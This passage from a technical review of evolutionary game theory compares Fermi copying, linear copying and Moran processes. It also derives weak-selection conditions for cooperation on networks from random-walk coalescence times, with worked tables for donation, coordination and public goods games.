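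Pairwise comparison behaves similarly. In the last row of the table above, A's chance is 1.02% at β = 0.001. With the same game and population of 100, it rises to 1.06% at β = 0.01 but falls to 0.19% at β = 0.1. Weak selection helps A because A gains more beyond the barrier than it loses before it. Under stronger selection, A rarely gets past the barrier. The one-third rule therefore no longer applies to a population of 100 at β = 0.1, even though a payoff advantage of 1 raises the probability of copying only from 0.5 to 0.525.

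The rule also assumes a fixed population size and games between two players. In simulations of growing populations, *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) found that a mutant's chance of takeover could rise with β even when x* was above one third. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) reports that in games with more than two players, the condition for a mutant to have a better chance than a neutral one is not directly linked to the equilibrium point. With three strategies, a single number no longer describes the population, so the exact derivation above does not apply. *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics* derives a weak-selection formula for that case, which agrees closely with a million simulated runs of a three-strategy coordination game.

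The comparison between A and B is less sensitive to β. Under the Fermi function, ρ_B/ρ_A is an exponential whose exponent is proportional to β, so selection strength changes the size of the advantage but not which strategy has it. Wu, García and colleagues (2013) report in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* that, in two-player games with two strategies, the same strategy stays ahead as β changes for any copying function that rises with the payoff difference. In three-player games, this holds for the Fermi function but not for every similar S-shaped curve. In one of their examples, the copying probability is based on the error function, and the order of the two strategies reverses as β grows. Which strategy is ahead can therefore depend on the exact shape of the copying function, which would be very hard to measure.

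### How far different rules agree

As the previous section described, the 2010 paper by Wu and colleagues reduces the shape of a copying function to one number, which rescales β. The paper treats the Moran process similarly. The fitness of an individual with payoff π is some function f(βπ) with f(0) = 1, and the rescaling number is the slope f′(0). After rescaling, every Moran process and every pairwise comparison rule with a nonzero slope gives the same fixation probability to first order in β, so they all obey the one-third rule.

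The rules begin to differ when terms in β² matter:

- **Pairwise comparison rules** still agree with each other at second order after rescaling. They can differ from third order on, where the curvature of the copying function enters.
- **Moran processes** can already differ from each other at second order, because the curvature of the fitness function matters. So do the payoffs themselves, as well as the differences between them.

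This can quickly become important in the donation game with ten individuals. The table adds two rules to the earlier calculation, both with a rescaling number of 1. Under linear copying, the probability of copying the role model is 1/2 + βΔ/4, where Δ is the role model's advantage. The Moran process uses the common fitness function 1 + βπ.

| β | Fermi copying | Linear copying | Moran process, fitness 1 + βπ |
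|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0941 | 0.0941 | 0.0941 |
| 0.1 | 0.0511 | 0.0510 | 0.0532 |
| 1 | 0.0000045 | 0.0000004 | 0 |

At β = 0.1 the two copying rules still give almost identical chances of takeover, but the Moran process now gives a different one. At β = 1 a cooperator is 11 times as likely to take over under Fermi copying as under linear copying. Under the Moran process it has no chance, because a lone cooperator has a payoff of −1 and therefore a fitness of zero. β cannot exceed 1 with this fitness function, because fitness would become negative.

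A copying rule whose slope is zero at equal payoffs can break the one-third rule. Wu and colleagues give the example of the cubic function from the previous section, 1/(1 + exp(−(βΔ)³)). Cubing the payoff differences gives large ones much more weight than small ones. From the formula in their paper, the threshold for x* in a large population works out to about 0.38 instead of 0.33. If two B-players earn 2 each, two A-players earn 3.5 each and a mismatched pair earns nothing, x* is 0.36. In this game, weak selection hinders a lone A-player under the Fermi function but helps it under the cubic one.

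Huang and colleagues extend the first-order result to rules in which β and the payoff enter separately, as they do in the fitness function 1 − β + βπ. Their condition for equivalence concerns the part of the rule that is proportional to β when β is small. In the Moran process, this part of the fitness must have the form

k × payoff + constant

For pairwise comparison, the corresponding part of the copying probability must have the form

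k × payoff difference + constant

The constants drop out at first order because they affect steps in both directions equally. This leaves the rescaling number, which is k divided by the baseline fitness for the Moran process, and 4k for pairwise comparison when learners copy half the time at β = 0. The Fermi function has k = 1/4, so its rescaling number is again 1. A fitness of 1 + β√π fails the condition because the β term is not proportional to the payoff, and no rescaling of β can fix this.

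If k is negative, the one-third rule is reversed, so selection helps a lone A-player when x* is above one third. k would be negative if learners preferred to copy those who were doing worse. If k is zero, the effect of selection depends on higher-order terms, as in the cubic example. Values of k above 1 amplify selection and values between 0 and 1 suppress it. This remained true at intermediate selection strength in the examples that Huang and colleagues computed.

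### Pairwise comparison and the Moran process

Researchers often choose between pairwise comparison and the Moran process without giving a reason. In *Fitness-based models and pairwise comparison models of evolutionary games are typically different*, Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2015) looked for cases where the choice makes no difference in a well-mixed population, whatever the game and selection strength, and found essentially one matching pair of models.

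Their argument starts from the ratio of downward to upward steps. In the Moran process, it is the fitness of a B-player divided by that of an A-player. In pairwise comparison, it is the probability that an A-player copies a B divided by the probability that a B copies an A. Let f be the fitness function and g the copying probability as a function of the role model's advantage. The ratios are equal in every game if

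f(x)/f(y) = g(x − y)/g(y − x)

for all x and y. This condition is also necessary. Consider games in which each strategy has a fixed payoff, so that the ratio is the same in every state. A higher ratio always means a lower chance of takeover, so two processes with equal chances must have equal ratios.

The right-hand side depends only on the difference between x and y, so the left-hand side must too. Among smooth functions, only exponentials have this property, so fitness must be exp(βπ), up to a constant factor and a rescaling of β. If g(x) and g(−x) must also add up to 1, the copying probability must be the Fermi function. Without that requirement, a few other rules are possible. For example, if every learner copied with half the Fermi probability, the population would change more slowly but the chances of takeover would be the same.

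Other pairs of rules can give very different results. Suppose A-players always earn 2 and B-players always earn 1, in a population of ten. At β = 1, a lone A-player takes over with probability 63% under Fermi copying and 34% under the Moran process with fitness 1 + βπ. As β grows without limit, the Fermi probability approaches 100%, but the Moran probability approaches only 50%, because an A-player's fitness is never more than twice a B-player's. Adding 10 to every payoff lowers the Moran limit from 50% to 14%, but has no effect on Fermi copying or any other rule that depends only on payoff differences.

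Selection can help a newcomer under one process and hurt it under the other. Wu and colleagues give an example with ten individuals in which this difference does not appear when selection is weak (small β), because the newcomer's chance of takeover improves under both processes. With stronger selection, its chance falls to zero under Fermi copying but rises to a positive limit under the Moran process with linear fitness.

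A learner that uses both payoffs, not just their difference, can match any Moran process by copying with probability f_r/(f_l + f_r), where f_r is the role model's fitness and f_l is the learner's. With fitness 1 + βπ at β = 1, a B-player earning 1 would copy an A-player earning 2 with probability 3/5, compared with 0.73 under the Fermi function. So the mismatch comes from combining a rule based on payoff differences with a fitness function that isn't exponential. *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors* also finds that the choice of fitness function is harmless under weak selection, and argues that natural assumptions leave only one suitable function under stronger selection.

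Papers still sometimes use the names of the two processes interchangeably. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) describes its well-mixed model as a Moran process but has players copy each other according to the Fermi function. The resulting chances of takeover are still those of a Moran process with exponential fitness. They would match those of a Moran process with linear fitness, which is equally common, only if selection was weak. Wu and colleagues expect two processes that always agree to be much harder to find on networks.

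## The chance of takeover on a network under weak selection

On a network, the chance of takeover depends on where the cooperators are as well as how many there are, so the exact formula of the previous section works only for a few very simple networks. The first general results were for regular networks, in which everyone has the same degree. According to *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (2019), Ohtsuki and colleagues used an approximation in 2006 to show that weak selection favours cooperation under death-birth updating if b/c exceeds the degree. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) proved this for all sufficiently large regular networks and any initial number of cooperators.

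Allen and colleagues devised a method that works for any weighted network. It starts from neutral drift, where the chance of takeover is easy to calculate, and then adds the first-order effect of β. McAvoy and Allen later extended the method to a much wider class of copying rules and to any starting arrangement.

### Weighting positions by reproductive value

Suppose first that β = 0. Learner i picks neighbour j as its role model with probability p_ij = w_ij/w_i, where w_ij is the weight of their tie and w_i is the learner's degree. McAvoy and Allen find each position's reproductive value v_i, the neutral chance that its strategy takes over, from a balance condition: in an average neutral step, the value that a position's strategy gains by spreading must equal the value it loses when the position's occupant copies someone else. Under pairwise comparison, this gives

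v_i = w_i/W

where W is the sum of all degrees. On a star with one central individual and five outer ones, the centre has a reproductive value of 1/2 and each outer position has 1/10. Death-birth updating gives the same values, because it also starts with a random learner who turns to a neighbour. Under birth-death updating the values are proportional to 1/w_i, so the centre has the lowest value, 1/26, and each outer position has 5/26.

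The cooperators' share is the sum of the reproductive values of the positions they hold. Under neutral drift, its expected change in any time step is zero. If the centre of the star cooperates and an outer individual defects, the outer one is five times as likely to copy the centre as the centre is to copy it. But the centre has five times the reproductive value, so the two possible changes balance. Since the share eventually reaches 0 or 1, the neutral chance of takeover equals the share at the start. A plain count of cooperators would tend to rise whenever the centre cooperated, even though payoffs had no effect.

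With selection, the expected changes in a strategy's share are no longer zero. Its chance of takeover is its starting share plus the sum of these expected changes over every step until one strategy has taken over. Each change is already proportional to β, so to first order we can calculate how often each arrangement of strategies occurs as if β were zero, ignoring the slight effect of selection in earlier steps on the arrangements.

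### Tracing strategies back to a common source

To find the chance of takeover in the donation game, it is enough to know how long each pair of positions holds different strategies under neutral drift. This is easiest to work out by tracing strategies backwards in time. The strategy now at position i came from a neighbouring position, which got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. The location of the source therefore moves as a random walk, going from i to j with probability p_ij. Once the walks from two positions meet, both strategies have the same source, so they are the same.

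The coalescence time τ_ij is the expected number of moves, counting those of both walks, until the walks from i and j meet. Only one individual can change strategy at a time, so only one walk moves at a time, and each is equally likely to be next. This gives one linear equation for each pair of different positions:

τ_ij = 1 + ½ × Σ_k (p_ik τ_kj + p_jk τ_ik)

with τ_ii = 0. A network of 100 individuals has 4,950 such equations, which a computer can solve easily. For eight Facebook networks, *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time* (2026) reports computing times of between 3 seconds and about 3 minutes on a laptop.

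If a newcomer appears at a random position, τ_ij is also the expected number of time steps in which i and j hold different strategies under neutral death-birth updating. Under pairwise comparison, the expected number is 2τ_ij, because learners keep their own strategy half the time, so the process takes twice as long.

On the ring of six from the first section, τ_ij depends only on the distance d between the two positions, so we can write it as τ_d. The equations are τ_1 = 1 + τ_2/2, τ_2 = 1 + (τ_1 + τ_3)/2 and τ_3 = 1 + τ_2. Their solution is τ_1 = 5 for neighbours, τ_2 = 8 for positions two apart and τ_3 = 9 for opposite positions.

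The final results depend on only a few averages of these times. We write t_n for the average coalescence time between the start and end of an n-step random walk along the ties, where each position is chosen as the start with probability equal to its reproductive value. On the ring, t_1 = 5. Half of all two-step walks return to the start, where the coalescence time is 0, and the rest end two positions away, so t_2 = 4. A three-step walk ends next to the start with probability 3/4 and opposite it with probability 1/4, so t_3 = 6.

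### Death-birth updating: competing with individuals two steps away

Under death-birth updating, the learner's neighbours compete with each other, so a cooperator competes with the other neighbours of its neighbours, who are two steps away. Allen and colleagues show that selection favours cooperation if a cooperator has a higher payoff, on average over the whole process, than an individual at the end of a two-step walk from it.

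Let t_end be the expected number of steps until one strategy takes over. The cooperator pays c throughout. It receives b while its neighbour also cooperates, which is for a time t_end − t_1. The individual two steps away pays c for a time t_end − t_2. It receives b for a time t_end − t_3, because its neighbours are three steps from the original cooperator. Cooperation does better than chance if

−c t_end + b(t_end − t_1) > −c(t_end − t_2) + b(t_end − t_3)

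The terms in t_end cancel. The fixation probability and the critical benefit-to-cost ratio are

ρ_C = 1/N + (β/2N) × [−c t_2 + b(t_3 − t_1)]

(b/c)* = t_2/(t_3 − t_1)

On the ring of six, the critical ratio is 4/(6 − 5) = 4. With b = 5 and c = 1, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 1/6 + 0.08β, slightly above the 1/6 expected by chance. For an unweighted regular network of degree k, the critical ratio is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), which approaches k as N grows.

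The difference t_3 − t_1 is large when a random walk often returns to its starting point on the second step, which happens when individuals have one strong tie. Suppose everyone in a large population has one tie of weight w and three ties of weight 1. The critical ratio is 4, the number of neighbours, when w = 1, but falls to 1.64 when w = 10 because benefits and strategies then pass mostly back and forth between the same two partners.

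On a star, by contrast, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. A walk of either one or three steps goes from the centre to a random outer position or from an outer position to the centre, so t_3 = t_1. Joining two large stars by a single tie between their centres lowers the critical ratio from infinity to 5/2.

### Pairwise comparison: competing with neighbours

Under pairwise comparison, the learner compares itself with the role model, so a cooperator's rivals are its immediate neighbours. Take a tie between cooperator j and defector i. Individual i is the learner and j the role model with probability p_ij/N, and the roles are reversed with probability p_ji/N. For small β, the Fermi function is 1/2 plus β/4 times the role model's advantage. The two halves cancel when we weight each change by reproductive value, as they did under neutral drift. What remains is the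 tie's contribution to the expected change in the cooperators' share:

(β/2N) × (w_ij/W) × (cooperator's payoff − defector's payoff)

Selection therefore depends only on payoff differences across ties that join a cooperator to a defector. We can extend the sum to all of a cooperator's ties without changing it, because a tie between two cooperators then counts twice with opposite signs. The question becomes whether a cooperator earns more, on average, than a random neighbour. That neighbour pays c for a time t_end − t_1 and receives b for a time t_end − t_2, so the condition is

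−c t_1 + b(t_2 − t_1) > 0

and the fixation probability is

ρ_C = 1/N + (β/2N) × [−c t_1 + b(t_2 − t_1)]

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, derive an equivalent formula for any undirected network.

The two times in this formula have a very simple relationship. Pick a tie at random in proportion to its weight, and start a walk at each end. The walks have not yet met, because no tie connects an individual to itself. After one of them moves, they are at the two ends of a two-step walk. So the expected number of moves from the ends of a tie is one more than from the ends of a two-step walk:

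t_2 = t_1 − 1

This is a special case of a recurrence that Allen and colleagues prove for all t_n. Substituting it into the formula for pairwise comparison gives

ρ_C = 1/N − (β/2N) × (c t_1 + b)

This probability is below 1/N whenever b and c are positive. So with averaged payoffs, weak selection under pairwise comparison opposes cooperation in the donation game on every undirected network without self-ties. Increasing the benefit b lowers cooperation's chance of takeover further.

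On a regular network of any shape, t_1 = N − 1, so the critical ratio is 1 − N. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, published the same value for birth-death updating on networks where everyone has the same total tie weight. A well-mixed population also has this critical ratio. For ten individuals with b = 3 and c = 1, the formula gives 0.1 − 0.6β, as in the previous section.

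We can also check the result on the ring, where a lone cooperator's strategy can only spread as a single block. This lets us use the exact formula for well-mixed populations, with the payoff differences at the ends of the block. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperators at the boundary earn 3.5 less than the neighboring defectors when there is only one cooperator or one defector, and 1 less otherwise. To first order, the chance of takeover is then 1/6 − 0.83β, which agrees with the result from coalescence times.

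The table compares the two rules on five networks. The last two rows give the limit as the number of outer individuals grows, calculated from coalescence times that Zhang and colleagues published. A "ceiling fan" is a star whose outer individuals are also joined in pairs.

| Network | t_1 | t_2 | t_3 | Critical ratio, death-birth | Critical ratio, pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of six | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | −5 |
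| Complete network of six | 5 | 4 | 4.2 | −5 | −5 |
| Star with five outer individuals | 2.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 | infinite | −2.33 |
| Two large stars joined at their centres | 6 | 5 | 8 | 2.5 | −6 |
| Large ceiling fan | 7 | 6 | 7.75 | 8 | −7 |

A negative critical ratio means that selection can favour spite, in which an individual pays a cost to harm its neighbours. Under pairwise comparison, spite does better than chance if the harm is more than t_1 times the cost. In a regular network of 100 individuals, the harm must exceed 99 times the cost, but on a large star about three times is enough.

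### What happens to the advantage of clustering

Cooperators form clusters under pairwise comparison, but on the ring in the first section, the defectors at the boundary benefited as much as the cooperators beside them. Averaged over the whole process, the benefits that cooperators gain from clustering and those that reach their neighbours almost cancel. As in a well-mixed population, a −b remains in the formula because cooperators don't help themselves. Allen, Lippner and Nowak describe a similar effect under birth-death updating, where helping a neighbour makes the neighbour's strategy more likely to replace the helper's.

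Birth-death updating may allow exceptions on weighted networks with unequal degrees. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (2026) reports that cooperation does no better than chance on any of the unweighted networks of three to eight individuals it considers, but for certain weighted networks it describes a critical ratio that approaches 1 as the scales of contact move further apart. Under pairwise comparison, changing the weights cannot have this effect, because the argument for t_2 = t_1 − 1 holds for any undirected weights.

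Self-ties change the result. Suppose everyone in a regular network spends a fraction p of their interactions playing against themselves, and picks themselves as role model equally often. The recurrence then gives t_2 − t_1 = Np − 1, and the critical ratio is (N − 1)/(Np − 1), or about 1/p in a large population. On a grid where each player has eight neighbours and also plays against itself, this ratio is about 9. A cooperator on this grid receives a ninth of its own benefit, so it gains from cooperating once b is more than nine times c. Weak selection therefore favours cooperation only when cooperating is in the individual's own interest. The other important assumption is that payoffs are averages, and a later section looks at accumulated payoffs on networks with unequal degrees.

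### Other games between two players

The result for the donation game is enough to compare any two strategies. Under weak selection, strategy A has a higher fixation probability than strategy B if

σR + S > T + σP

where A takes the cooperator's place in the payoff table. The number σ, called the structure coefficient, depends on the network and the copying rule but not on the payoffs. Allen and colleagues calculate it from the critical ratio in the donation game:

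σ = ((b/c)* + 1)/((b/c)* − 1)

A high σ means that what each strategy earns against itself matters more than what it earns against the other. For death-birth updating, the formula gives σ = (t_2 + t_3 − t_1)/(t_1 + t_2 − t_3). For pairwise comparison, the critical ratio is −t_1, so

σ = (t_1 − 1)/(t_1 + 1)

On a regular network this equals (N − 2)/N, the same as in a well-mixed population. Adding up the payoff differences in the previous section gives the same value. The same strategy, A or B, is therefore more likely to take over on a ring, a grid and a random regular network of the same size. In a large population, it is the risk-dominant strategy.

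Death-birth updating can favor a different strategy than pairwise comparison does. On a large regular network of degree 4, σ is 5/3 under death-birth updating. In a coordination game with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2, the left side of the condition is then 6.67 and the right side 6.33, so A has the advantage. Under pairwise comparison, σ is close to 1, the two sides are about 4 and 5, and B has the advantage.

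Unequal degrees can change which strategy has the advantage, even under pairwise comparison. With R = 5, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, A has the advantage on any regular network of 100 individuals, where σ = 0.98. On a star of 100, t_1 is only 2.96 and σ falls to 0.49. Then σR + S is about 2.5 and T + σP is about 3.5, so B has the advantage.

Comparing A with a neutral newcomer takes more work. McAvoy and Allen classify processes by how many individuals' strategies must be considered together to describe the first-order effect of selection. In the donation game, a cooperator's effect on its partner's payoff doesn't depend on the partner's strategy, so the method needs only pairs of random walks. In most other games it does, and the calculation also needs the expected time until three walks meet. The number of equations then grows as the cube of the population size, which is still manageable. A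 network of 100 individuals has 161,700 sets of three positions.

Once the coalescence times are known, the same approach can be used for many variants of the model. In *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, for example, the fixation probability again has one term in b and one in c, and social comparison changes only their coefficients.

### How many networks can support cooperation

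Allen and colleagues calculated the critical ratio for 1.3 million unweighted networks of 100 to 150 individuals, which they generated with ten random models. Under death-birth updating, 71% had a positive critical ratio, so cooperation could do better than chance if the benefit was large enough. Every positive ratio in this sample was higher than the network's average degree. As the average degree rose, cooperation became harder and eventually impossible.

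The 71% depends on which models they chose and how dense the networks were, so it doesn't estimate the share of real social networks that could support cooperation. Their complete lists of small networks avoid this problem, but show that the share varies with size:

| Individuals | Connected networks | Positive critical ratio under death-birth updating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 |
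| 6 | 112 | 43 |
| 7 | 853 | 400 |

Under pairwise comparison, the corresponding number is zero in every row, and zero for the 1.3 million larger networks too.

Knowing everyone's degree is not enough to predict the critical ratio. Allen and colleagues found some networks of six individuals with identical lists of degrees, such as 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, but different critical ratios. The average degree is not always a lower limit on the critical ratio either. If many large stars are all joined to each other at their centres, the critical ratio approaches 3/2, although the average degree is 2.

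They also tested whether the weak-selection results hold when selection is not extremely weak. They simulated death-birth updating on four kinds of network with 100 individuals, c = 1 and β = 0.025. Cooperating then reduces an individual's reproductive rate by 2.5%, which matches the measured cost of a cooperative behaviour in yeast. On each network, the cooperators' chance of takeover rose above 1/100 at close to the predicted benefit. Here βcN = 2.5, which is too large for the first-order formula to give reliable probabilities, but the formula can still approximately predict this threshold.

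### Games that change with play

Zhang and colleagues examined whether cooperation could succeed under pairwise comparison if players' actions changed the game. In their main example, each pair of neighbours plays a donation game. If both cooperate, the benefit in their next game is b_1. Otherwise it is a lower amount, b_2. They approximated this with a fixed game in which R = b_1 − c, S = −c, T = b_2 and P = 0.

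On a large regular network, cooperators then have a higher fixation probability than defectors if b_1 − b_2 is more than 2c. This threshold follows from the structure coefficient and doesn't depend on the network. Once b_1 − b_2 is greater than c, two cooperators earn more than a defector against a cooperator, so the game becomes a coordination game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. At 2c, cooperation becomes risk-dominant, and the same threshold applies in a large well-mixed population. To do better than a neutral newcomer in a well-mixed population, cooperation must also satisfy the one-third rule, which raises the required difference to 3c.

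These thresholds assume that the population is large compared with the benefits as well as with the degree. With σ = (N − 2)/N, the exact requirement for cooperators to do better than defectors is

(b_1 − b_2)/c > (2(N − 1) + 2b_2/c)/(N − 2)

For N = 100 and c = 1, the right side is 2.06 if b_2 = 2 and 4.06 if b_2 = 100. These match the values of about 2 and about 4 that Zhang and colleagues report.

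Their simulations also covered a network with very unequal degrees, using β = 0.01 and ten million runs for each estimate. With b_2 = 2, cooperators took over more often than expected by chance once b_1 passed a threshold close to the predicted value. When the game stayed the same, they never exceeded chance. These results support the formula for pairwise comparison more directly than the death-birth simulations of Allen and colleagues do.

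Rewarding mutual cooperation in this way doesn't help in every game. In the snowdrift game, both players receive the benefit if at least one of them cooperates, and two cooperators share the cost. A lone cooperator therefore also loses when the benefit falls from b_1 to b_2. By the one-third rule, cooperation does better than chance in a large well-mixed population only if b_1 is above 1.25c + (b_1 − b_2)/2, so a bigger difference between the two benefits makes this condition harder to meet. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of effect on a network under pairwise comparison.

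### Games in groups, and punishment

In a public goods game, each group member can contribute an amount c to a common pot, which is multiplied by r and split equally among all members. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) studies such games under pairwise comparison in an infinite population. Each individual plays in a group with its k neighbours and in the group centred on each neighbour. The paper assumes weak selection and networks without triangles, and uses an approximation based on pairs of neighbours. A strategy's growth again depends on how much its players earn compared with their immediate neighbours.

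Cooperation spreads if r is greater than k + 1, the same condition as in a well-mixed population. A contributor then gets back more than c from its own contribution, so individual and group interests no longer conflict.

The network makes a difference when there is a third strategy, whose players contribute and also pay to fine each defector in the group. In a well-mixed population, defection can always resist a small number of punishers, however large the fine, because the punishers pay to fine many defectors while the average defector hardly ever meets a punisher. On a network, the defectors next to a punisher pay fines often, and they are the ones who compete with the punisher to be copied.

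With k = 4, r = 3, c = 1 and a cost of 0.7 for each fine imposed, Wang and colleagues' formula gives a critical fine of about 4.6. With larger fines, defectors die out whatever the starting mix of the three strategies, leaving contributors and punishers. With fines below about 0.9, punishment works better in a well-mixed population than on the network.

In another version, punishers pay a fixed amount into a fund, and defectors pay a fine if their group includes at least one punisher. With the same numbers, a fine above 2.75 prevents defectors from taking over permanently but doesn't eliminate them. Punishers displace defectors, contributors who don't pay for punishment displace punishers, and defectors then displace those contributors. Earlier simulations at a selection strength of 2 produced similar patterns for both kinds of punishment, although the exact boundaries between outcomes differed.

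## How many neighbours a learner consults and how it weighs its own payoff

Death-birth updating and pairwise comparison have very different effects on cooperation, and they also differ in how many neighbours a learner consults and how much weight it gives its own payoff. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, introduced a copying rule in which the number of neighbours and the weight can vary separately.

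### A copying rule with two settings

Chance picks a learner i, which consults a random selection of s neighbours. Its own payoff has weight θ, and the neighbours it consults share the remaining 1 − θ equally. With fitness f = exp(βπ) as before, the learner copies a consulted neighbour j with probability

(1 − θ)f_j / [(1 − θ) × total fitness of the consulted neighbours + θ × s × f_i]

Otherwise it keeps its own strategy. Several familiar rules are special cases, where k is the learner's degree:

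| Rule | Neighbours consulted (s) | Weight of own payoff (θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 1 | 1/2 |
| Imitation updating | k | 1/(k + 1) |
| Death-birth updating | k | 0 |
| Neutral drift | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the learner always copies the one neighbour it consults, so payoffs have no effect at any selection strength.

For the donation game on a regular network, weak selection gives the critical benefit-to-cost ratio

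(b/c)* = [2θ(N − 1) + (1 − θ)A(N − 2)] / [(1 − θ)A(N/k − 2) − 2θ]

where A = k(s − 1)/(s(k − 1)), which rises from 0 when the learner consults one neighbour to 1 when it consults them all. For 100 individuals with four neighbours each, the formula gives these values:

| Neighbours consulted | Own payoff counts as much as each neighbour's | Own payoff ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −99 | payoffs have no effect |
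| 2 | 11.5 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

The top entry in the middle column is for pairwise comparison. Consulting a second neighbour makes the most difference, because it turns a negative ratio into a positive one. Each further neighbour helps less. In a very large population, the middle column becomes k + 2(k − 1)/(s − 1), where s is the number of neighbours consulted. With k = 4, this is 10, 7 and 6 for two, three and four neighbours.

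If a learner consults only one neighbour, changing θ, the weight it gives its own payoff, cannot make pairwise comparison favour cooperation, because the critical ratio is −99 for every θ above zero. With two neighbours, raising θ from 1/3 to 1/2 raises the critical ratio from 11.5 to 19.8, and when θ is above about 0.88, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also simulated the rule on networks with unequal degrees. The number of neighbours consulted again made no difference to cooperation when learners ignored their own payoffs, as long as they consulted at least two. When learners gave their own payoff equal weight, consulting more neighbours again helped cooperation.

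### One-step and two-step competition

Each update can involve two contests. The consulted neighbours compete with the learner, which may keep its strategy, and they also compete with each other to be copied. As in the previous section, the rivals are direct neighbours in the first contest and two steps apart in the second. Selection favours cooperation if

2θ × (cooperator's advantage over a neighbour) + (1 − θ)A × (cooperator's advantage over an individual two steps away) > 0

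where both advantages are average payoff differences over the whole process under neutral drift. The factor of 2 appears because a cooperator competes with a neighbour both when the cooperator is the learner and when the neighbour is. The factor A reflects the chance that a learner who consults the cooperator also consults a given rival.

The coalescence times from the previous section give the size of each advantage. For 100 individuals with four neighbours each, they are proportional to

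- −99c − b over a neighbour
- −98c + 23b over an individual two steps away.

A bigger benefit makes the first contest harder to win, because a cooperator's neighbours receive the benefit. It makes the second contest easier, because a cooperator is more likely than an individual two steps away to have cooperating neighbours. Winning the second contest can also turn a neighbour into a cooperator, who then provides the benefit to the original cooperator.

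When learners consult two neighbours and weigh all three payoffs equally, the two contests count in the ratio 3 to 2. The condition is then

3(−99c − b) + 2(−98c + 23b) > 0

or b/c > 11.5, as in the table. With four neighbours consulted the ratio is 1 to 2. Under pairwise comparison there is no second contest, since the learner has only one candidate to copy. If learners ignore their own payoffs, there is no first contest, and the number of neighbours consulted affects only how strongly selection acts, not which strategy it favours.

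Wang, Zhou and colleagues compare the first contest to "status quo bias", people's tendency to stick with what they already do, especially when it is going well. In the donation game this tendency protects defectors, who do well beside cooperators.

### When learners differ

The table also suggests that cooperation should be harder to sustain if individuals consult an average of three neighbours but some consult more than others. Moving from three neighbours to two raises the critical ratio by 3.7, while moving from three to four lowers it by only 1.2. Wang, Zhou and colleagues simulated 100 individuals with five neighbours each and found that this variation did hinder cooperation, except when learners ignored their own payoffs, in which case it had no effect.

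A difference in θ between cooperators and defectors has a much larger effect. Wang (2026), in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, uses the same copying rule but lets θ depend on the learner's current strategy. Under weak selection, cooperators then have the higher fixation probability whenever they give their own payoff more weight than defectors do, almost regardless of the game. This happens because θ also sets how often a learner keeps its strategy when payoffs do not matter. Suppose θ is 0.55 for cooperators and 0.5 for defectors on a regular network of 100. At β = 0, a cooperator beside a defector is 0.9 times as likely to switch as the defector is, which raises a lone cooperator's chance of takeover from 1% to 10%. The advantage comes from switching less often, so any other strategy would gain from it just as much.

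Wang finds that on networks where some individuals have more neighbours than others, cooperation is easiest when the well-connected individuals consult more neighbours and, unless the average θ is low, also weigh their own payoffs more heavily. Wang looked for this pattern among 23,243 well-connected software developers on GitHub, a site where people contribute to each other's code. Their collaborators contributed to other people's projects at the highest average rate, 0.54, when the developer scored high on a measure of firmness and had recently looked at collaborators' work, compared with 0.33 when neither was true. After statistical controls, only firmness clearly predicted collaborators' contributions.

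This evidence supports the model only weakly. The measure of firmness combines consistent behaviour with a tendency to reject outsiders' contributions, and neither shows how heavily developers weigh their own payoffs. The data also cover only eight days, so they cannot show that firm developers made the people around them more cooperative.

### A possible reversal in group games

The results so far concern games between pairs, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues also apply their rule to the public goods game from the previous section, where contributions are multiplied by r and shared in groups of k + 1. In this game, a cooperator's contribution also benefits rivals two steps away, because they belong to some of the same groups. This can remove the advantage of competing with them.

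The outcome depends on the network's clustering, the proportion of pairs of an individual's neighbours that are themselves connected. The table gives the value of r above which weak selection favours contributing in a population of 100 when only one of the two contests takes place. When both take place, the critical value lies between the values for each contest alone.

| Degree | Clustering | One-step competition only | Two-step competition only |
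|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 15 | 0.4 | 18.9 | 13.6 |
| 15 | 0 | 18.9 | 19.5 |

In the first two rows, two-step competition is better for cooperation, as in the donation game. In the last row it is worse, so contributing does better when learners consult fewer neighbours and give their own payoff more weight. Wang, Zhou and colleagues explain that clusters of cooperators are easy to exploit when the network has few triangles, so it helps if cooperators hold on to their strategy.

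Their formula implies that this reversal is of limited importance. Without clustering, it requires k(k + 1) > 2(N − 1), which means at least 14 neighbours in a population of 100. It also occurs only when r must exceed the group size for selection to favour contributing, and at such values of r the game is no longer a social dilemma.

### Consulting people from different groups

People often belong to several separate groups, such as a workplace and a sports club. A hypergraph represents this by listing the members of each group, instead of building groups from ties between pairs. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, study copying on hypergraphs. In their model, a learner picks s of its groups at random, consults q peers in each, and copies one of these peers with probability proportional to fitness. Under the basic rule,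 the learner ignores its own payoff, as in death-birth updating.

Under weak selection, the effect of s and q on cooperation depends on a single number, which Lin and colleagues call information diversity. It is the chance that two randomly chosen peers among those consulted come from different groups:

D = (sq − q)/(sq − 1)

Consulting two peers in each of four groups has the same effect as consulting three in each of five, because D is 6/7 in both cases. The next table applies the formula to a public goods game in which everyone belongs to six groups of four.

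| Groups consulted | Peers from each | Information diversity | Critical value of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 4.00 |
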